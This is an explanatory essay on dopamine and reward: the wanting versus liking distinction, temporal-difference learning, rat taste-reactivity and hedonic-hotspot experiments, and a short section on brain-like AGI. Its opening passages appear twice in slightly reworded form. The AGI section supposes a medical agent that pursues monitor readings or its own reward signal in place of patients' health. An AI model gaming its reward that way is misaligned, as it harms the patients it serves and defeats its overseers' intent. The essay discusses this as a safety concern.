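# Dopamine, Wanting and Liking, and What a Brain-Like AGI Would Pursue

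## Reward, dopamine and learned value

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others. The cells that matter most for reward sit in the midbrain, in the ventral tegmental area and the neighbouring substantia nigra. Their fibres run forward to the striatum, a large structure that helps select actions, and to the nucleus accumbens at its base. Food, sex and addictive drugs all activate this system in animals. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* and found wide agreement that dopamine is crucial to reward in some sense, but much less agreement about what it contributes. The question also matters to some AI safety researchers, who expect that future machines may learn what to value in roughly the way brains do. If they are right, how dopamine works bears on what such a machine would try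 to get.

Most people assume that we want things because we like them, as when someone takes a second slice of cake because the first was good. On this view, wanting is just the memory or expectation of pleasure. Psychologists assumed this too. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls that until the late 1980s his group considered wanting and liking "two semantic sides of the same psychological coin".

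### Dopamine as pleasure

The idea of a pleasure system in the brain goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats will work for electrical stimulation of some parts of the forebrain but not others. Olds soon called these areas "pleasure centers". For about two decades it was unclear which chemical was responsible, as the neuroscientist Roy Wise recounts in *Dopamine and Reward* (2008). An early theory favoured noradrenaline, a close chemical relative of dopamine, but it lost support once researchers had drugs that blocked one and not the other. In one of Wise's experiments, rats pressed a lever for injections of amphetamine. Moderate doses of a dopamine blocker made them press more, as rats also do when the amphetamine is weak. If the blocker had merely slowed them down, they would have pressed less.

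In the best-known experiment, from 1978, Wise and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food pellets and then gave them pimozide, a dopamine blocker. On the first test day the rats pressed about as often as usual. After two days of retraining without the drug, they started the second test normally but gave up early, and they gave up earlier still in the third and fourth tests. A comparison group got no drug, and no food on test days. Those rats pressed 200 times on the first test, then 100, 50 and 25, a decline much like that of the drugged rats. Another group received pimozide in the home cage on the first three test days and were tested with the lever only after the fourth dose. They pressed avidly, so the first group's decline was not simply due to the drug building up in the body and wearing them out. Among the drugged rats, only those that had tasted the food under pimozide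 gave up.

Wise took this to mean that food was less enjoyable without dopamine. He proposed that dopamine synapses turn sensory signals into "the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". His proposal became known as the anhedonia hypothesis because the blocker was thought to remove pleasure.

The experiment measured lever pressing, which a rat may stop because the food no longer tastes good, because the food no longer attracts it, or because eating no longer refreshes what it learned about the lever. The number of presses looks much the same in all three cases. Wise argues against the second explanation because a drug that removed motivation should have reduced pressing from the first minute, and this one did not. But he also attributes the early presses to habit, and a habit can continue for a while without much current motivation. I would not want to settle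 the matter on lever presses alone, and in the end the people working on it didn't either.

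## Reward, dopamine and learned value

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others. The dopamine cells that matter most for reward are in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres run forward to the striatum, which helps to select actions, and to the nucleus accumbens at its base. Food, sex and addictive drugs all activate this system in animals. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* and found wide agreement that dopamine is crucial to reward in some sense, but much less agreement about what it contributes. The question also matters to some AI safety researchers, who expect that future machines may learn what to value in roughly the way brains do. If they are right, understanding dopamine could help predict what such a machine would pursue.

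Most people assume that we want things because we like them, and that wanting is just remembered or expected pleasure. Someone takes a second slice of cake, for example, because the first was good. Psychologists assumed this too. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues considered wanting and liking "two semantic sides of the same psychological coin".

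### Dopamine as pleasure

The idea of a pleasure system in the brain goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats will work for electrical stimulation of some parts of the forebrain and not others. Olds soon wrote of "pleasure centers". It took about two decades to settle which chemical was responsible, as the neuroscientist Roy Wise recounts in *Dopamine and Reward* (2008). An early theory favoured noradrenaline, a close chemical relative of dopamine, but it lost ground once researchers had drugs that blocked one and not the other. In one of Wise's experiments, rats pressed a lever for injections of amphetamine. Moderate doses of a dopamine blocker made them press more, as rats also do when the amphetamine is weak. If the blocker had merely slowed the rats down, they would have pressed less.

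Wise's hypothesis takes its name from a 1978 experiment in which he and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food pellets and then gave them pimozide, a dopamine blocker. On the first test day the rats pressed about as often as usual. In a second test under the drug, after two days of retraining, they started normally but gave up early, and in the third and fourth tests they gave up earlier still. A comparison group that got no drug, and no food on test days, pressed 200 times in the first test, then 100, 50 and 25, a decline much like that of the drugged rats. A further group received pimozide in the home cage on the first three test days and were tested with the lever only after the fourth dose. Unlike the rats that had tasted the food under pimozide, they pressed avidly, so the drug had not simply built up in the body and worn the rats out.

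Wise took this to mean that food was less enjoyable when the drug blocked dopamine. He proposed that the brain's dopamine junctions turn sensory signals into "hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". This became known as the anhedonia hypothesis, because it implies that blocking dopamine removes pleasure.

The experiment measured lever pressing, and a rat may stop pressing because the food no longer tastes good, because the food no longer attracts it, or because eating no longer refreshes what it learned about the lever. These explanations are hard to distinguish by counting presses. Wise argues against the second explanation on the grounds that a drug that removed motivation should have reduced pressing from the first minute, and this one did not. But he also attributes the early presses to habit, which can continue for a while without much current motivation.

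Berridge and Robinson at first agreed with Wise, writing in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) that "Initially, we too believed the dopamine = pleasure hypothesis." They gave it up only when rats with blocked or destroyed dopamine systems still showed normal pleasure at sweet tastes. Wise's position changed too. Berridge and Robinson call this a retraction, but Wise maintains that his 1982 statement was always about motivation and reinforcement, which pleasure usually accompanies. He adds that pleasure cannot be a necessary accompaniment, because stressful events raise dopamine too. His 1982 wording partly supports him, but he also wrote that under dopamine blockers "all of life's pleasures" lose their power to arouse the animal, so readers had good reason to think he meant pleasure.

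### Liking, wanting and conscious wanting

Once researchers stopped assuming that wanting and liking always go together, they had to define each separately. Liking is an animal or person's immediate pleasure response to a reward. Rats cannot report how food tastes, so researchers infer liking from their facial and body reactions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

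Wanting, which Berridge and Robinson also call incentive salience, is the motivational pull of a reward or a cue (any event that has come to predict the reward, such as the smell from a bakery). It makes rewards and cues grab attention and draws the animal towards them, often in a short surge. It can act without awareness and without any expectation of pleasure.

Conscious wanting is desire in the everyday sense, for a goal that a person can state and expects to value. Berridge links it to memory and to beliefs about which actions lead to which results, and thinks it depends less on dopamine than incentive salience does. The two kinds of wanting usually favor the same goal, and incentive salience adds urgency. They can also conflict, as when someone sincerely intends to stop taking a drug but still feels drawn to it.

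Robinson and Berridge describe a case of wanting without awareness. Marian Fischman let cocaine users choose between two buttons, one delivering salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low to produce any feeling or measurable change in the heart. The users told her that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. This is good evidence that a drug can influence choice without pleasure and without the person noticing. It is weaker evidence for a wholly unconscious desire, because the participants already used cocaine and may well have been hoping for some, even though they did not know which button supplied it.

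### Learned value and the prediction error

A cue becomes attractive through learning, which neither liking nor wanting explains. The standard account of this learning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that improve by trial and reward.

A reinforcement learning program has a reward function, which scores what is happening right now. An animal's reward function is innate. Pain scores badly, and food scores well if the animal is hungry. The program also builds up learned value, an estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to. A restaurant has learned value for a hungry person standing outside it, even though the person isn't eating yet. The program learns when this estimate is wrong. The reward prediction error is the reward obtained or newly expected minus the reward previously expected. It is positive when things go better than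 expected, negative when they go worse, and zero when they go as expected, in which case there is nothing to learn.

The temporal-difference rule turns this into arithmetic:

error = reward + discounted next value − current value

or, in the notation of *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2015), a paper that models dopamine in this way,

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

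Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the learned value at time t, and V(t+1) is the learned value one step later. The discount factor γ is between zero and one and makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. After each step the learner multiplies the error by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to V(t).

Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable moments and food worth 1 always follows. The learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting (γ = 1). On the first trial the tone has no value, so the food is a complete surprise and the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Half of that error is added to the tone's value, which rises to 0.5. On the second trial the learner expects 0.5 when the food arrives, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the tone's value rises by half of that to 0.75.

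Meanwhile an error has appeared at the tone. The learner expects nothing just before the tone and 0.5 when it sounds, so the rule gives an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, although no food has come yet.

| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the food | Tone's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

The reward prediction error moves from the food to the tone. It stops there because nothing predicts the tone. If a light regularly came on before the tone, the error would eventually move to the light.

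Monkeys' dopamine neurons behave in much this way. Early in training they fire strongly at an unexpected drop of juice, and later they fire at the earliest cue that predicts it (*Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, 2005). *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) reports that in a task with several steps, the size of their responses closely matched the temporal-difference error.

The rule also covers missing rewards. If the food doesn't come on the fifth trial, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 0.9375, a large negative number, so dopamine neurons should go quiet. Rat recordings in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) support this for the cells as a group, though single cells are noisier. Of 44 neurons, 13 fired significantly more at an unexpected reward and 7 fired significantly less when an expected one didn't arrive. Both effects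 faded as the rats got used to the new arrangement.

These findings show what dopamine firing correlates with, but not how the burst at the tone affects the animal. The burst may be a teaching signal that adjusts learned value, it may make the animal want the tone at that moment, or it may do both.

Agents can also use what they have learned in two ways. A model-free agent acts on stored numbers, such as the tone's value in the table. Its choices are quick but slow to correct, because the tone's value changes only through further experience with the tone. A model-based agent keeps a model of what leads to what and works out the likely result of an action before taking it. If it learns elsewhere that the food is now poisoned, it can ignore the tone the next time it sounds. Dopamine activity seems to reflect some of this richer knowledge. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic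 dopamine activity* (2019) describes an experiment in which animals were first exposed to stimulus A followed by stimulus B, and then to B followed by a reward. Afterwards their dopamine neurons responded to A, even though A had never come before a reward.

### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do the full range of thinking that people do. A brain-like AGI would do this by learning and choosing with the same kinds of algorithm as the human brain. Nobody has built one, as Steven Byrnes, the researcher who has written most about the idea, notes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), which announces a revision of his long series on the subject. He argues that today's large language models are different because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation, so good behaviour in a chatbot is little evidence of how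 a brain-like agent would behave.

Byrnes argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. He places its reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, evolutionarily old structures beneath the cortex, and traces every human desire, including compassion and justice, to it directly or indirectly. He argues that if engineers set the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, to always return zero, it would make random moves forever and never come to care about justice. This shows that a learner of this kind needs a reward function to want anything, but not that human motives have no other source. Byrnes also holds that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker believe it has innate machinery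 of its own. If Pinker's side is right, a machine with only a learning algorithm and a reward function would resemble a person less than Byrnes expects.

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function, and Byrnes warns that the wrong code could produce an agent indifferent to whether people live or die. Even well-chosen code would not settle what the agent pursues, because the agent would act on learned value, which the reward function only trains. If engineers rewarded a medical agent whenever a patient recovered, the agent might come to pursue the patients' health, as intended. It might instead pursue the cues that usually come before the reward, such as normal readings on a monitor, much as value passed from the food to the tone. Or it might pursue the reward signal itself and look for a way to set it high with no patient involved.

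## How the brain produces liking and how it is measured

The case against the anhedonia hypothesis depends on knowing what a rat enjoys, which lever presses can't show. Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan uses the taste reactivity test, in which the experimenter puts a taste directly into the rat's mouth and watches its face.

### The taste reactivity test

*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015) traces the test to the early 1970s, when Steiner described how human infants' faces respond to tastes. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted it for rats. A surgeon fits a thin plastic tube that opens inside the rat's cheek and comes out at the top of its head. After about a week of recovery, the experimenter places the rat in a transparent chamber and pumps one millilitre of sugar water through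 the tube over one minute. A camera films the rat's mouth in a mirror under the floor, and an observer who does not know which drug the rat received scores the video in slow motion.

The observer sorts the movements into positive, negative and neutral. Sugar usually makes a rat stick out its tongue and lick its paws, which count as liking. Bitter quinine makes it gape, shake its head, rub its chin on the floor and wash its face, which count as disgust. Plain water mostly produces neutral mouth movements, or the rat lets it drip out. Some movements happen singly and others in long bouts, so the observer scores one point for each gape or sideways tongue protrusion, but one point for every two seconds of rhythmic tongue protrusion and one for every five seconds of paw licking. This keeps the most common movement from dominating the total.

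Chimpanzees, orangutans, monkeys and mice react to these tastes much as rats and human babies do. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, call these reactions homologous, meaning that the species inherited them from a common ancestor. Common ancestry makes it more plausible that a rat's tongue protrusions and a baby's reflect the same process, but it doesn't show that the rat and the baby have the same feeling, since an expression could be older than the feeling that people now associate with it.

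### Why eating and licking mislead

How much a rat eats, how often it licks a spout and which of two foods it chooses are much easier to measure, but they depend on wanting as well as liking, because the rat has to approach the food and start eating.

How much an animal eats can be a misleading measure of how much it likes the food. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger, makes rats eat, and the psychologist Bartley Hoebel suggested that it might do so by making food taste better. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this idea with the taste reactivity test. Castro and colleagues report that the stimulated rats ate more than four times as much food but showed no more liking for sugar than before. If anything, they showed more disgust.

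Liking can also change when intake does not. After damage to the central amygdala, rats that are short of salt still show liking reactions to very salty water, but they no longer seek it out or drink more of it. Lick counts, like food intake, are unreliable measures of liking, because drugs that block dopamine shorten rats' bouts of licking at sugar water without changing their facial reactions.

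### Hedonic hotspots

With a measure that doesn't depend on the rat's appetite, Berridge's laboratory could test which parts of the brain increase liking. The experimenters inject a tiny amount of a drug into one spot in the brain, infuse sugar water into the rat's mouth, and compare its reactions with those of the same rat after an injection of plain fluid. They repeat this at many spots in many rats and map the results. They use the term "hedonic hotspots" for the small areas where a drug increases liking.

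Much of this work uses DAMGO, a synthetic drug that activates mu-opioid receptors, the main target of morphine. To estimate how far the drug acts, experimenters stain brain tissue for Fos, a protein that many nerve cells make after a burst of activity. In the nucleus accumbens, the Fos increase extended no more than about half a millimetre from the injection. According to the review *Controlling feeding behavior by chemical or gene-directed targeting in the brain*, the cells that make Fos need not be the ones the opioid acts on directly, because its effect may reach them through neighbouring cells.

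The best-studied hotspot is in the front upper quarter of the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens. It is about one cubic millimetre, which Berridge and colleagues put at 30% of the medial shell and less than 10% of the accumbens. Injecting DAMGO there doubled or tripled liking reactions to sugar. In most of the rest of the shell it left them unchanged, and in a "coldspot" towards the back it reduced them. But the rats ate more after injections almost anywhere in the shell. Even after injections in the coldspot, they ate more than four times their normal amount.

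A second hotspot, of about 0.8 cubic millimetres, lies at the back of the ventral pallidum, a structure that receives much of the output of the accumbens. Injecting DAMGO there roughly doubled liking reactions and also made the rats eat more. At the front of the ventral pallidum, DAMGO had the opposite effect, and the highest dose nearly eliminated liking reactions. Bicuculline, which blocks the inhibitory transmitter GABA, increased eating wherever the experimenters injected it in the ventral pallidum but did not change facial reactions at any site.

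Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, a part of the striatum that receives signals about smell. They tested three drugs: DAMGO, orexin (a peptide from the hypothalamus linked to hunger and arousal) and muscimol, which imitates GABA. All three nearly doubled liking reactions when injected near the midline, but none increased them when injected further out. The table gives liking reactions as a multiple of those after an injection of plain fluid.

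| Site | Drug | Inside the hotspot | Elsewhere in the same structure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumbens shell | DAMGO | 2 to 3 | Mostly unchanged, lower towards the back | Berridge and colleagues |
| Ventral pallidum | DAMGO | About 2 | Lower at the front | Berridge and colleagues |
| Olfactory tubercle | DAMGO | 1.73 | 0.61 | Murata and Berridge |
| Olfactory tubercle | Orexin | 1.83 | No significant change | Murata and Berridge |
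| Olfactory tubercle | Muscimol | 1.98 | No significant change | Murata and Berridge |

The 0.61 is less certain than the other figures for the tubercle because the overall test across all the drugs at that outer site was not significant, although the direct comparison between DAMGO and plain fluid was. The difference between the inner and outer sites is much clearer. The doublings are also best treated as approximate. In a later experiment that targeted the accumbens and pallidum hotspots in the same rats, the average liking score was 21 after plain fluid, 29 after DAMGO in the accumbens and 31 after DAMGO in the pallidum, increases of only 37% and 47%. However, about a third of the injections missed the hotspots, which lowered the averages.

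The hotspots seem to work together. Injecting naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, into one of these two hotspots prevented DAMGO in the other from increasing liking. However, DAMGO in the accumbens still made rats eat more when naloxone blocked the pallidum hotspot. Murata and Berridge looked for similar cooperation by measuring Fos in distant regions after injecting DAMGO into the tubercle. Fos rose in the pallidum hotspot and in one in the orbitofrontal cortex, but neither increase remained significant after they corrected for comparing 22 regions.

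Other chemicals besides opioids increase liking. Anandamide, a substance the brain makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, more than doubled liking reactions when injected into an accumbens hotspot that overlaps the opioid one. *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* (Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler, 2018) found that adding naloxone to the injection eliminated this effect. Naloxone alone did not change the rats' reactions to sugar. Anandamide therefore seems to need the brain's own opioids to increase liking, but ordinary enjoyment of sugar does not depend on opioids in that hotspot. Orexin increases liking in the ventral pallidum hotspot as well as in the tubercle.

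These drugs amplify existing pleasure. Murata and Berridge saw no liking reactions after the injections until sugar reached the rat's mouth. This also suggests that the drugs don't simply trigger tongue movements.

Nearly all of these results come from one laboratory and its collaborators. *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot* (Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support from Zurich. The researchers recorded from one of the two main types of output neuron in the medial shell while mice drank condensed milk. At the front of the shell these neurons became quieter as the mice drank, and at the back they briefly became more active. Activating the front neurons with light reduced licking in all 13 mice. Activating the back neurons reduced licking in 7 of 11 mice, but the average change was not significant. These results support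 a special role for the front of the shell in consuming rewards. But the researchers counted licks, not facial reactions, so a change in wanting could explain the results just as well.

### What happens when the ventral pallidum is damaged

If a drug acting on a brain region increases liking, that region can add to pleasure, but pleasure may not depend on it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to remove the region or switch it off.

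In 1962 Philip Teitelbaum and Alan Epstein reported that rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus stopped eating. When the experimenters put sweetened milk in the rats' mouths, the rats gaped and let it dribble out. For a time this looked like evidence that the lateral hypothalamus produced the pleasure of food, but the damage also extended forward into the ventral pallidum. Howard Cromwell and Berridge later compared the effects of smaller lesions. As Castro and colleagues describe, damage to any of several neighbouring regions stopped rats from eating, but only damage to the ventral pallidum made them react to sugar with disgust.

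Chao-Yi Ho and Berridge narrowed the site to the back half of the ventral pallidum, which also contains the hotspot. They found that temporarily silencing this area with muscimol caused the same switch from liking to disgust, so the effect did not depend on permanent injury. In 2015 Castro and colleagues knew of no other place in the brain where damage or silencing caused this switch. The back of the ventral pallidum can therefore increase liking and is also necessary for normal liking. For the accumbens hotspot, there is good evidence only that it can increase liking.

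### Do the reactions show pleasure?

A sceptic could say that sticking out the tongue at sugar is just a reflex, like blinking at a puff of air. There is some support for this, since rats still make the usual faces at sweet and bitter tastes after surgeons cut the connections between the brainstem and the forebrain. The brainstem can therefore produce the movements by itself.

But in intact rats the response to the same taste can change, which should not happen with a fixed reflex. Hunger increases liking reactions to sugar and fullness reduces them. A strongly salty solution normally produces disgust reactions, but it produces liking reactions when the rat needs sodium. If the experimenter follows a sweet taste with an injection that causes nausea, the rat later gapes at that taste. Rats with the brainstem cut off from the forebrain can still make the faces, but hunger no longer changes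 their reactions and they cannot learn the aversion. Very different tastes can also produce the same reactions: sugar and weak salt water both produce liking reactions, and rats drink both in preference to plain water.

Given these findings, the reactions very likely track how good the taste is for the rat at that moment, rather than simply identifying the chemical in its mouth. People's ratings of food change in the same direction with hunger, fullness and learned aversion. But the reactions don't establish that the rat feels pleasure, because an animal could in principle evaluate a taste, and show the result on its face, without feeling anything.

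The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux takes roughly this view of emotions in general. He argues that an emotion is a conscious feeling, that verbal reports are the best evidence for one, and that science cannot determine whether animals feel anything when they react. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that emotions require concepts that only humans have. Berridge replies that LeDoux applies a double standard, because nobody can be certain of another adult's feelings either. He also argues that verbal reports can be wrong, because people sometimes invent reasons when asked to explain their reactions.

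His main evidence that reactions can occur without feelings comes from an experiment with thirsty people. They saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them, and their ratings of their own mood did not change. Yet they poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered to pay more for it after happy faces than after neutral ones, and did less of all three after angry faces. This is good evidence that people can react emotionally without knowing it, but weaker evidence for unconscious liking, because pouring, drinking and paying all depend on wanting, as food intake does in rats.

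Questionnaires don't measure liking cleanly in humans either. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) describes several that clinicians use to assess a loss of pleasure. The Fawcett-Clark scale, for example, asks people to imagine scenes such as a beautiful sunset and rate how much pleasure they would feel, which tests imagination and memory as well as enjoyment. The paper reports that some depressed patients still react normally to pleasant things in front of them, and suggests that they may rate pleasure low because they no longer value it as they did. The closest human equivalent of the rat test is therefore a rating that someone gives while tasting something.

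The taste reactivity test is also limited to tastes. Rats make no comparable face for cocaine, and nobody has used the test to show that the same hotspots increase the pleasure of drugs, sex or company. Brain scans offer some indirect evidence that they do. Berridge and colleagues note that cocaine, sex, food and money all activate the human ventral pallidum, including the part that corresponds to the hotspot in rats. But a scan cannot show whether that activity produces the pleasure, and in rats the same structure also drives eating.

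## What happens to wanting and liking when dopamine is removed or raised

The taste reactivity test let researchers check Wise's hypothesis directly. If dopamine produces pleasure, a rat that loses its dopamine should stop licking its lips at sugar, and a rat with extra dopamine should lick them more. Berridge, Robinson and their colleagues tested both predictions and found that changing dopamine greatly altered the rats' pursuit of food but hardly affected their facial reactions to sugar.

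### Destroying dopamine cells

In 1989 Berridge, Venier and Robinson injected 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that kills dopamine cells, into the substantia nigra of rats. The rats stopped eating and drinking, but they reacted as healthy rats do when the experimenters put sweet, sour or bitter solutions into their mouths.

Berridge and Robinson later pointed out several weaknesses in this experiment. The toxin had removed only 85% of the dopamine on average, and some researchers think the full effects appear only when more than 90% or 95% is gone. Nobody had measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where much of it probably survived because it comes from the ventral tegmental area. The neuroscientist Jane Stewart also suggested that the toxin might have disconnected the forebrain from the face. The brainstem would then have kept producing lip-licking as a reflex, without any feeling in the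 forebrain.

In the 1998 experiment, researchers injected the toxin where the fibres from both dopamine areas run close together. Twenty-eight rats received the toxin, and ten received only the fluid it came in. Of the 28, two died and four began to eat again. Twelve still refused both rat chow and soft cereal 17 days after surgery, and the analysis covers only these. The researchers kept them alive by feeding them diluted condensed milk through a stomach tube, and measured their remaining dopamine after the tests. In the table, "neostriatum" means the larger, upper part of the striatum, and each group includes the one below it.

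| Rats that had stopped eating | Number | Dopamine lost in neostriatum | Dopamine lost in accumbens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 90% | 74% |
| More than 98% lost in neostriatum | 8 | 98.8% | 85% |
| More than 99% lost in both | 3 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

Strictly, only three rats in the experiment had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in both regions, though Robinson and Berridge's 2024 review describes the experiment's rats that way.

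The twelve rats made about as many liking reactions to sugar water as the controls did, and made more to a strong solution than to a weak one. The eight with the greatest loss in the neostriatum made more liking reactions than the controls, 5.9 on average against 3.3. The three with almost no dopamine left in either region showed neither this increase nor a drop. Three rats are too few to rule out a modest loss of pleasure. But if dopamine produced the pleasure of sugar, removing 99% of it should have nearly abolished the reactions, an effect that would have been visible even in three rats.

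The experimenters tested Stewart's suggestion by teaching the rats to dislike a new taste. They gave eight of the dopamine-depleted rats and seven controls an unfamiliar sweet mixture, then injected lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After three pairings, both groups had switched from liking reactions to disgust to the same degree. A rat whose forebrain is cut off from its brainstem can't learn this, so the forebrain must still have been controlling their reactions. All three of the most depleted rats showed more disgust after the pairings, although one made as many liking reactions as before.

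Diazepam, a sedative that makes rats eat more, increases liking reactions to sugar in healthy rats, and it did the same in rats that had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum. In the three most depleted rats, the average score rose from 4.65 to 14.3, a large increase but not a statistically significant one with so few animals.

The rats had problems with movement, as people with Parkinson's disease do, but they could still make most of the movements that eating requires. They licked and chewed normally when food was already in their mouths, and other rats with the same damage groom themselves as much as healthy rats or more. Yet the starving rats did not try to eat food that was lying in front of them. Berridge and Robinson concluded that food had lost its incentive salience, meaning that its sight and smell no longer attracted the rats.

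The review *Dopamine in the Brain* describes an experiment by Siobhan Robinson and colleagues on mice genetically unable to make dopamine. The mice had to learn which arm of a T-shaped maze held food. Without treatment they barely performed the task. Caffeine got them moving by some route that does not need dopamine, and they ran the maze. When the researchers later restored dopamine with the drug L-dopa, the mice already knew where the food was, so they must have learned it without dopamine. The researchers also concluded that the mice still liked the food, but this is less secure because choosing an arm of the maze depends on wanting as well as liking.

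### Blocking dopamine in rats

Drugs that block dopamine receptors give the brain only minutes or hours to adapt, compared with weeks after a toxin. These drugs reduce how much rats eat and how hard they work for food. Berridge and Robinson report that pimozide and haloperidol, two of the drugs on which the anhedonia hypothesis was based, do not shift rats' facial reactions from liking towards disgust.

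Researchers disagreed about whether blocking dopamine reduces liking. Parker and colleagues found that when a taste lasted more than a few minutes, pimozide gradually reduced liking reactions and increased disgust. That would fit Wise's finding that drugged rats press normally at first and then give up. Peciña and others then re-examined the effect with Parker's group, and the crucial evidence for a loss of pleasure did not replicate. By 1998, according to Berridge and Robinson, every laboratory that had studied the question agreed that the drugs did not reduce liking. Drugged rats did make fewer movements of some kinds, but Berridge and Robinson attribute this to general sluggishness, because a loss of pleasure should also have increased disgust.

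### Raising dopamine

Liking remains normal without dopamine, so it does not need dopamine. Extra dopamine might still add pleasure, as extra opioids do in a hedonic hotspot.

Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) tested the effect of raised dopamine in mutant mice. A protein called the dopamine transporter normally clears dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells. The mutants had only about a tenth of the usual amount of this protein, so they had about 70% more dopamine in those gaps. They ate and drank more than ordinary mice. When trained to run down an alley for a sweet reward, the mutants left the start sooner, stopped less on the way and needed fewer trials to learn the task. Their facial reactions to sugar showed no more liking than those of ordinary mice. Rømer Thomsen and colleagues cite this result alongside others in animals and people in which raised dopamine increased wanting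 without changing liking.

A mutation acts throughout the brain and throughout life, so the mice might have developed differently in other ways. Cindy Wyvell and Berridge (2000) avoided this problem by injecting amphetamine, which makes nerve cells release dopamine, into the accumbens of ordinary adult rats. The rats had learned to press a lever for sugar, and had learned separately that a certain cue meant sugar was coming. In the test the lever delivered nothing, so the rats could not be responding to the taste. They pressed more when the cue came on, as rats normally do, and amphetamine made this increase much larger. The drug did not increase their liking reactions to sugar.

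These two experiments are strong evidence against the idea that dopamine causes liking, because each measured wanting and liking in the same kind of animal with the same kind of reward, and only wanting changed. But both used sugar, and drugs may be different. Cocaine and amphetamine raise dopamine, and people take them partly because they feel good. Berridge and Robinson list this among the phenomena that seem not to fit their theory. Both drugs also raise noradrenaline, and cocaine raises serotonin as well, so the euphoria need not come from dopamine. The best way to find out is to lower dopamine in people and ask them how much they like the drug.

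### Lowering dopamine in people

Unlike rats, people can rate their pleasure and their desire separately. Several groups have suppressed dopamine in volunteers, either with drugs that block it or with an amino acid drink that slows its production in the brain, and then offered them a reward. Robinson and Berridge report that suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they said they liked them.

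They also cite tests of patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells. Some of these patients had been diagnosed with anhedonia, and some were apathetic about food and other rewards, but they gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. People who report getting little pleasure from life can therefore still enjoy a milkshake. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from rats in one respect. Parkinson's disease usually spares more dopamine in the accumbens than in the upper striatum, so the patients' enjoyment might depend on the dopamine that remained.

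Measuring people's facial reactions avoids some of the problems with ratings described earlier. *Exploring wanting and liking during positive human-animal interactions* (Truong, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Korb and colleagues that resembles the rat test. Volunteers took amisulpride, which blocks D2 and D3 dopamine receptors, or naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. Amisulpride reduced their motivation to get a reward but did not change their positive facial reactions while they consumed it. Naltrexone reduced both. The rat experiments, which came from a different laboratory, predict this pattern.

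Truong and colleagues gave amisulpride and naloxone, another opioid blocker, to 30 young female pigs, then let each pig spend ten minutes with a familiar person who stroked and scratched it. At the highest dose, both drugs made the pigs slower to approach, but neither changed how long they stayed in contact. The researchers had expected the opioid blocker to shorten contact by making it less pleasant. Every pig had its placebo session first, so some of the delay may have come from growing used to the test. Time in contact is also a poor measure of liking because, like food intake, it depends on wanting. The experiment is more useful as a guide to doses, which was one of its aims, than as a test of what dopamine does.

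A single dose may also miss effects that take days to build up. In *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, Osugo, Wall and colleagues (2025) gave healthy volunteers amisulpride for seven days and a placebo for another seven, without volunteers or investigators knowing which was which. The researchers report that the drug impaired motivation, pleasure and emotional expression. If so, this would be the clearest evidence in people that blocking dopamine reduces liking.

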